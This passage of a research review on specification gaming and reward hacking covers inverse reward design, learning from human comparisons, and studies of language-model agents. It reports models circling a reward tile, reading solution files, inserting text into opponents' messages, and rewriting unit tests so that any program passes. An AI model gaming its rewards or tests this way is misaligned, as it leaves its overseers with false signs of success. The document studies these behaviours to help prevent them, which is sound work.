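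Anyone judging a child must also decide whether the child used a loophole deliberately or misunderstood the request. This problem does not arise with the robot arm, because specification gaming need not be deliberate. Some parents said that their children had started using loopholes at two, but the researchers thought it more likely that these children had honestly misunderstood. Murthy, Bridgers and colleagues (2023) similarly note in *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior* that machines that maximise a score do not first work out what the designer meant and then choose another reading.

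To classify the loopholes that children and language models invented, Murthy and colleagues defined a loophole as an action that fits a possible interpretation of the request but not the intended one. For example, a father tells his son it is time to get in the tub, and the boy climbs into the empty bath and keeps playing with his Lego. The researchers also had a category for actions they could not clearly classify, often because the wording was ambiguous. A similar category would suit box surfing.

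### How the law manages with gaps

Contracts and statutes are incomplete too, but people still rely on them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain how, using the example of a worker paid a fixed amount for each box she carries across a room. Nobody mentioned vases when she took the job. If a vase later appears in her path, she walks around it, but a robot with the same reward would knock it over.

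She does this because her contract includes *implied terms*, obligations that the parties never wrote down but courts and social norms supply. If she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. The same norms protect her from unreasonable demands, such as having to finish the job when her employer has locked her out. Both parties can accept an incomplete contract because they can roughly predict how a neutral third party would fill the gaps.

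Perhaps the worker should knock the vase over if the boxes contain equipment that doctors urgently need, but not if the vase is sacred to the patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing all such norms into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract, so they want machines to learn to predict what a community would consider wrong.

A rule's purpose can matter even when its wording seems clear. In a reply to Hart, the legal scholar Lon Fuller imagined local people who wanted to put a Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. A truck is a vehicle, but there is little reason to exclude this one if the rule is meant to keep the park quiet and safe. People who thought the memorial ugly could still cite the rule, and a judge would then have to decide what the rule was for.

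Interpretation of this kind cannot always recover an existing intent. When nobody foresaw a case, a court's ruling is partly a new decision. Courts can handle such cases because they have a procedure for deciding them and people accept the results. Gomez's experiment used a small-scale procedure of this kind, in which two models wrote the rules for judging each problem without seeing the solutions. Most designers decide for themselves, sometimes after seeing a score they like.

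A good interpreter also considers why someone chose particular words or examples. *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy* proposes that an AI with a close enough model of the speaker could work out what the speaker meant. This method is only an untested sketch, but it suggests a practical way to narrow down the 1,024 rules, since no designer would have most of them in mind.

Suppose an observer of CoinRun initially thinks the designer is equally likely to want the agent to get the coin or just to run to the end. Designers who want it to get the coin always include one. If one in 20 designers who only want it to run to the end also adds a coin, the probability that the coin is the goal is 1/(1 + 0.05), or about 95%. This figure depends on knowledge about designers, which is not in the reward or the agent's behaviour.

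### What is left of the claim

Krakovna and colleagues' claim that no objective test exists is too strong if it means there is never a fact to find. There is a fact about whether the arm stacked the bricks as its designers wanted. There is no fact only when the relevant person had no view, or had one too vague to settle the case.

Whether an agent behaved as intended depends on whose intent counts and when that person formed it, but an evaluator who knows both can often get a definite answer.

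The claim that holds up best is that nobody can tell from the behaviour and the reward alone whether an agent did what its designer meant, as the example of two researchers running Krenn's program illustrated. In *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, LaCroix defends the broader thesis that robust value alignment requires linguistic communication. Language makes it much easier to convey an intent, and designers of language models already use it in prompts. But the word "some" in the gold ring scenario shows that a sentence can need interpreting too. According to *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, exploiting such an ambiguity requires a model to infer what the other party wants, so a model can understand the user's intent and still act against it.

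A reward is still evidence of intent. If a designer gives a reward of 1 for stacked bricks and 0 for everything else, the designer very probably wants stacked bricks. But this inference assumes that the designer specified roughly the right reward, which is in doubt whenever a solution looks like gaming.

Even a complete record of what the researchers said and wrote might not settle whether they intended to allow box surfing. Someone who used the simulator to prepare real robots would have to reject box surfing, because real robots could not copy it, but someone studying how agents come to use tools could keep it. If the original researchers had not considered the question, they were free to decide either way.

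## How can designers bring a specification closer to their intent?

Potential-based shaping stops an auxiliary reward from changing the task, and inoculation prompting can limit what a language model learns from cheating, but neither corrects a faulty main reward. A designer who suspects the main reward is wrong can have the agent take it less literally, can replace it with people's judgements, or can look for its faults before relying on it.

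### Treating the written reward as evidence

A designer usually writes a reward with particular situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that a robot should treat the reward as evidence of what the designer wants in those situations and stay uncertain about what she wants in others. In their example, an engineer builds a robot to reach a target across lawns and dirt paths. Her reward favours short routes and discourages driving on grass. She never expects lava, so the reward does not penalise it, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive through it.

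Their model assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work where they test them:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the average true reward, in the training environment, of the behaviour that the written reward produces. β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the true reward from the written one.

Suppose the engineer can write only two rewards, one that sends the robot round the grass and one that sends it across. If she dislikes grass, going round is worth 10 to her and going across is worth 6. If she likes grass, the values are reversed. With β = 0.5, an engineer who dislikes grass writes the first reward with probability e⁵/(e⁵ + e³) = 0.88, and one who likes grass writes it with probability 0.12. If the robot initially treats the two preferences as equally likely and then receives the first reward, it should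 assign probability 0.88 to her disliking grass.

The reward doesn't change the robot's beliefs about whether the designer likes lava, because the training environment contains no lava. Any given reward would serve her equally well there whether she hates lava or loves it.

The robot still has to choose a route. Suppose it gives equal probability to rewards of −50, 0 and 50 for crossing the lava. Reaching the target adds 20 and each step subtracts 1. The route across the lava takes 4 steps, and the route around it takes 8.

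| Value of crossing the lava | Return of the short route | Return of the long route |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | −34 | 12 |
| 0 | 16 | 12 |
| 50 | 66 | 12 |
| Average | 16 | 12 |

A robot that maximises the average takes the short route, as it would if it took the written reward literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot plan for the worst case, which favours the long route. The drawback, shown in the third row, is that the robot avoids the unfamiliar ground even when it is valuable, and gets 12 instead of 66. In their own example, the robot leaves a giant pot of gold alone.

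They tested the method on small grid maps. The training maps had only dirt and grass around the target, and the test maps also had 5% lava. Robots that used the method entered the lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. This was true even when the robot had no lava detector and had to work from 50 numbers describing each square. Both kinds of robot did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

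In another test, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. On the new map, some squares registered as a target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The literal robot went to those squares, while the cautious one went to a target that both sensors detected.

The method addresses rewards that work in training but fail elsewhere. It assumes that the reward did work in training and that the robot has a record of the environments the designer considered. The first assumption fails for the boat in CoastRunners. One version of the method treats the behaviour that the written reward produces in training as an expert demonstration, so the boat's circling would count as evidence that its designers wanted it to circle. The true reward must also be among the candidates the robot considers, and in these experiments the candidates were all weighted sums of features.

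### Asking the designer about unfamiliar situations

The robot could stop avoiding the unfamiliar ground if someone specified a reward for it. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a program that works out what to ask the designer. The designer first writes a reward that works in a few environments. Using the same probability model, the program estimates which true rewards are still plausible, then searches a large collection of environments for the one where the designer's answer would rule out the most of them. The designer revises the reward to work there too, and the process repeats. Designers can instead write a separate reward for each new environment, which earlier research found easier.

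In the lava example, another map of dirt and grass would provide no information about lava. A map with lava could determine which of the three values is right, providing log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of information. To simplify the calculation, He and Dragan assumed that the designer's next reward would be the true one. Real designers will often get it wrong, but they found that the assumption worked well in practice.

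They tested the program on a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and obstacles. The car's reward was a weighted sum of six features. In experiments with simulated designers and with robotics experts, the program found more difficult test cases and sped up reward design. Unlike PAIRED, which also searches for useful environments but takes the reward as given, this program looks for environments where the reward is in doubt.

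The designer still has to supply the collection of environments, or a simulator that can generate them. If no environment contains lava, the program's queries cannot cover it. The designer also has to recognise bad driving when the program shows it.

### Learning the reward from comparisons

A backflip is easy to recognise but hard to describe in numbers. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to do one without writing a reward for it. Instead, people compared short clips of the robot's behaviour, a method that Christiano, Leike and colleagues describe in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*.

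The agent starts by moving at random. From time to time, a person sees two clips of its behavior and picks the one closer to the goal. A program then searches for the reward function that best explains the person's choices so far, and the agent trains on that reward. As the agent improves, the program shows the person the pairs of clips for which its predictions of their choice are least certain.

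A common way to fit such a reward assumes that

P(person prefers clip 1) = 1/(1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards the program assigns to the two clips. If clip 1 gets 2 points more than clip 2, the predicted chance that the person prefers it is 88%. Whenever the person's choices differ from the predictions, the program adjusts the reward function.

According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, while the agent practiced for about 70 simulated hours. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, which multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that depended on height and other quantities, but the resulting flip was less elegant. In Atari games, training on human comparisons sometimes beat training on the game's own score, because human feedback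 was more helpful for learning the intermediate steps. The method can also teach goals that the score doesn't reward, such as driving level with the other cars in a racing game instead of passing them.

The learned reward can only be as good as the judgements behind it. The robot hand that only appeared to be grasping objects had learned from comparisons like these. People mistook false grasps for real ones, and fitting a reward function to their choices could not correct the mistake, because a function that scored false grasps highly fit those choices well. Adding thick white lines to the scene as depth cues fixed this fault, but the lines would not have helped anyone judge whether a real grip was firm enough.

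Human comparisons replace the main reward but don't change the environment. People can still reject an exploit of the environment if they can see it in the clips they compare. Anyone who objected to box surfing, for example, could have picked the clips without it. But a brief clip of the evolved radio's output would have looked like the output of a steady oscillator, so the exploit wouldn't have been visible.

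A language model can make the comparisons instead of a person, as Llama 2 did for NetHack, or write the code for a reward function. Both approaches address the reward and rely on the model interpreting the request correctly. This is risky, since rewording Llama 2's instructions changed what the NetHack agent learned to do.

A model that writes code can also produce many candidate rewards quickly, but the designer must then choose between them. Training an agent on each and keeping the best requires a separate measure of success. It is also a faster version of the trial and error that led experts to overfit their rewards in Booth and colleagues' grid game.

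### Patching and its limits

Designers can correct any part of the specification by fixing faults as they appear in trained agents, but only if somebody notices the faults. In hide-and-seek, box surfing appeared long after the researchers had stopped the hiders from running away. *AI Finds A Way* advises designers to keep distrusting a new objective even after extensive testing.

The same paper describes an exploit that people could not see in the output. CycleGAN, an image program that does not use reinforcement learning, had to turn aerial photographs into realistic maps and then back into the original photographs. Since a simple map cannot show every detail of a photograph, the program learned to hide the rest in the map as faint noise. In one case, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared in the rebuilt photograph, although that part of the map looked plain grey.

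Someone who checked only the maps would have approved them. The rebuilt photographs were suspicious because they were better than the maps should have allowed. Such a result is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove an exploit. Krenn's 10-dimensional state also looked too good to be true, and it was genuine.

### Measures that stay out of training

Designers can detect exploits more easily if they have a second measure of success that they never train on. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 24,379 maths problems in a set-up with a known loophole, and also measured how well it solved problems when the loophole was closed.

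| Training method | Highest score with loophole closed | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0 |
| Restricted updates, tightest version | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Restricted updates, loosest version | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

With ordinary training, the reward reached about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps, which would have looked like success to a designer who checked only the reward. For the restricted versions, the researchers first trained the model briefly on clean examples and recorded the main directions in which its weights changed. They then allowed reinforcement learning to change the weights only along those directions.

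Designers would have gotten much of the benefit by using the second measure only to decide when to stop ordinary training. At its best point, the model scored 0.505, not far below the highest score in the table. Deng and colleagues call their study preliminary, and it covers a single model with 3 billion parameters. They could close the loophole because they knew what it was. If designers don't know about a loophole, their second measure may have it too.

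*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converts the AI Safety Gridworlds, nine small grid games from 2017, into text for language models. Five of the games give the agent an observed reward and also come with a separate hidden score that measures what the designers want.

One of these games, Boat Race, rewards the agent for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but the hidden score measures progress around the track. With no training on the game, GPT-5-mini ended up stepping on and off a single arrow tile, even after writing in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth. A larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps.

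Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller Qwen models on the observed reward. The models did badly on both measures before training, and afterwards their observed reward was much higher than their hidden score. In Boat Race, the two larger models reached an observed reward of about 22 by stepping on and off a tile, but their hidden score was near 0. In Absent Supervisor, where a shortcut reduces the agent's reward only when a supervisor is present, the largest model reached about 40 on the observed reward and 25 on the hidden score. The gap remained when Çağatan and Zhao gave credit for individual steps, asked the model to explore, gave it a longer record of its past moves or rewarded randomness.

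The researchers attribute this to poor exploration, because the models settle on the first strategy that earns a high reward. Their figures suggest the observed reward mattered at least as much. The model that completed laps in Boat Race earned an observed reward of 24, hardly more than the 22 for going back and forth. In Absent Supervisor, 40 is about the highest observed reward available. More exploration would therefore have gained the agents little, and a designer would have had to change the reward.

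Exploration better explains the failures in Island Navigation, where the observed reward and the hidden score are the same. The smaller models learned to walk into the water, which ended the episode and avoided the penalty for further steps, but one run of the largest model learned to reach the goal. In another game where the reward and score are the same, training clearly helped at every model size.

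The prompts described the grid and the available moves but not the goal, so most of these results concern faulty rewards rather than cheating on a stated task. When the researchers told one untrained model to complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48 without that instruction.

An agent can also get a good hidden score by accident. In a game that tests whether an agent accepts being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41, close to the maximum, because it mistook the tile that switches it off for an item to collect and walked into it.

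### Planting exploits on purpose

Designers can also build an exploit into an environment and record whether agents use it. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, did this with 21 text games by giving the model access to a small set of files. In single-player games, the files might include the solution or buggy code. In two-player games, they included the opponent's instructions and a file that could insert text into the opponent's messages. A program detects when the model uses an exploit, so the results don't depend on judges who may disagree.

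They tested twelve models. The table shows how often five of them used each exploit at least once in three consecutive games.

| Model | Read the solution | Used the bug | Read opponent's instructions | Inserted text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% | 20.2% |
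| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% | 25.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% | 28.5% |

A low rate for one exploit is weak evidence of a low rate for others. Gemini, for example, seldom used the bugs but was far more likely than the other four models to insert text into its opponent's messages.

In separate tests with five models and three puzzles, most models used the exploits more often as the puzzles became harder. Telling the models to follow the rules reduced hacking, and explicitly banning hacking reduced it further but did not eliminate it. Pressure had little effect, though Claude and Gemini hacked less when they were told they would be replaced if they lost. When models played ten games of Wordle in a row and could remember earlier games, they often took several games to find the exploit, but they almost always used it again after the first time.

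The prompts for the main comparison did not forbid reading the files, so some models may have opened them out of curiosity or because they assumed they were allowed to. Roth and colleagues acknowledge this, but point to repeated use and to written reasoning in which models recognised that they were cheating. The tests with an explicit ban are stronger evidence. The method measures how readily a model uses known exploits and assumes that the original game has no others.

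Some developers run similar checks themselves. According to Roth and colleagues, Anthropic has used classifiers, held-out tests and impossible problems to look for reward hacking by Claude. It has not released the classifiers, so outsiders cannot easily tell how many exploits the classifiers miss.

### Why difficult tasks encourage cheating

Designers can also plant exploits to see how cheating develops during training. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models on programming problems and let them edit the function that tested their answers. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed every test.

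From the start of training, both models tried to rewrite the tests, but their own programs failed the new ones. After about 10 training steps, they mostly tried to solve the problems. After about 25 steps, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing them with lines that only printed a message, so any program passed.

If a model solves a problem with probability p and its program always compiles, it earns 0.5 + 3p on average for honest work and 3.5 for successful tampering. At p = 0.05, honest work earns 0.65. Successful tampering earns more at any p below 1, but a model that often succeeds honestly has less to gain from it and more honest successes to learn from. With easier problems, one of the two models never went back to tampering, while the other, which solved fewer of them, did. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct programs could contribute to each training step,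 both models went back to tampering sooner.

Designers can therefore make cheating less likely by choosing training problems that the model can sometimes solve. This changes the range of training situations but doesn't fix the faulty test function. It is also harder when training is meant to teach the model to solve problems it can't solve yet.

Wu and Tang instead propose reducing the reward when a model's internal activity resembles a pattern associated with taking shortcuts. They found this pattern by comparing pairs of sentences unrelated to programming, and it distinguished tampering from other attempts very well. However, the penalty is itself an auxiliary reward, so a model might learn to tamper without producing the pattern. Ordinary reinforcement learning hardly changed the pattern, but they checked this in models trained without the penalty. They also note that stopping a model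 from editing its tests is generally simpler.
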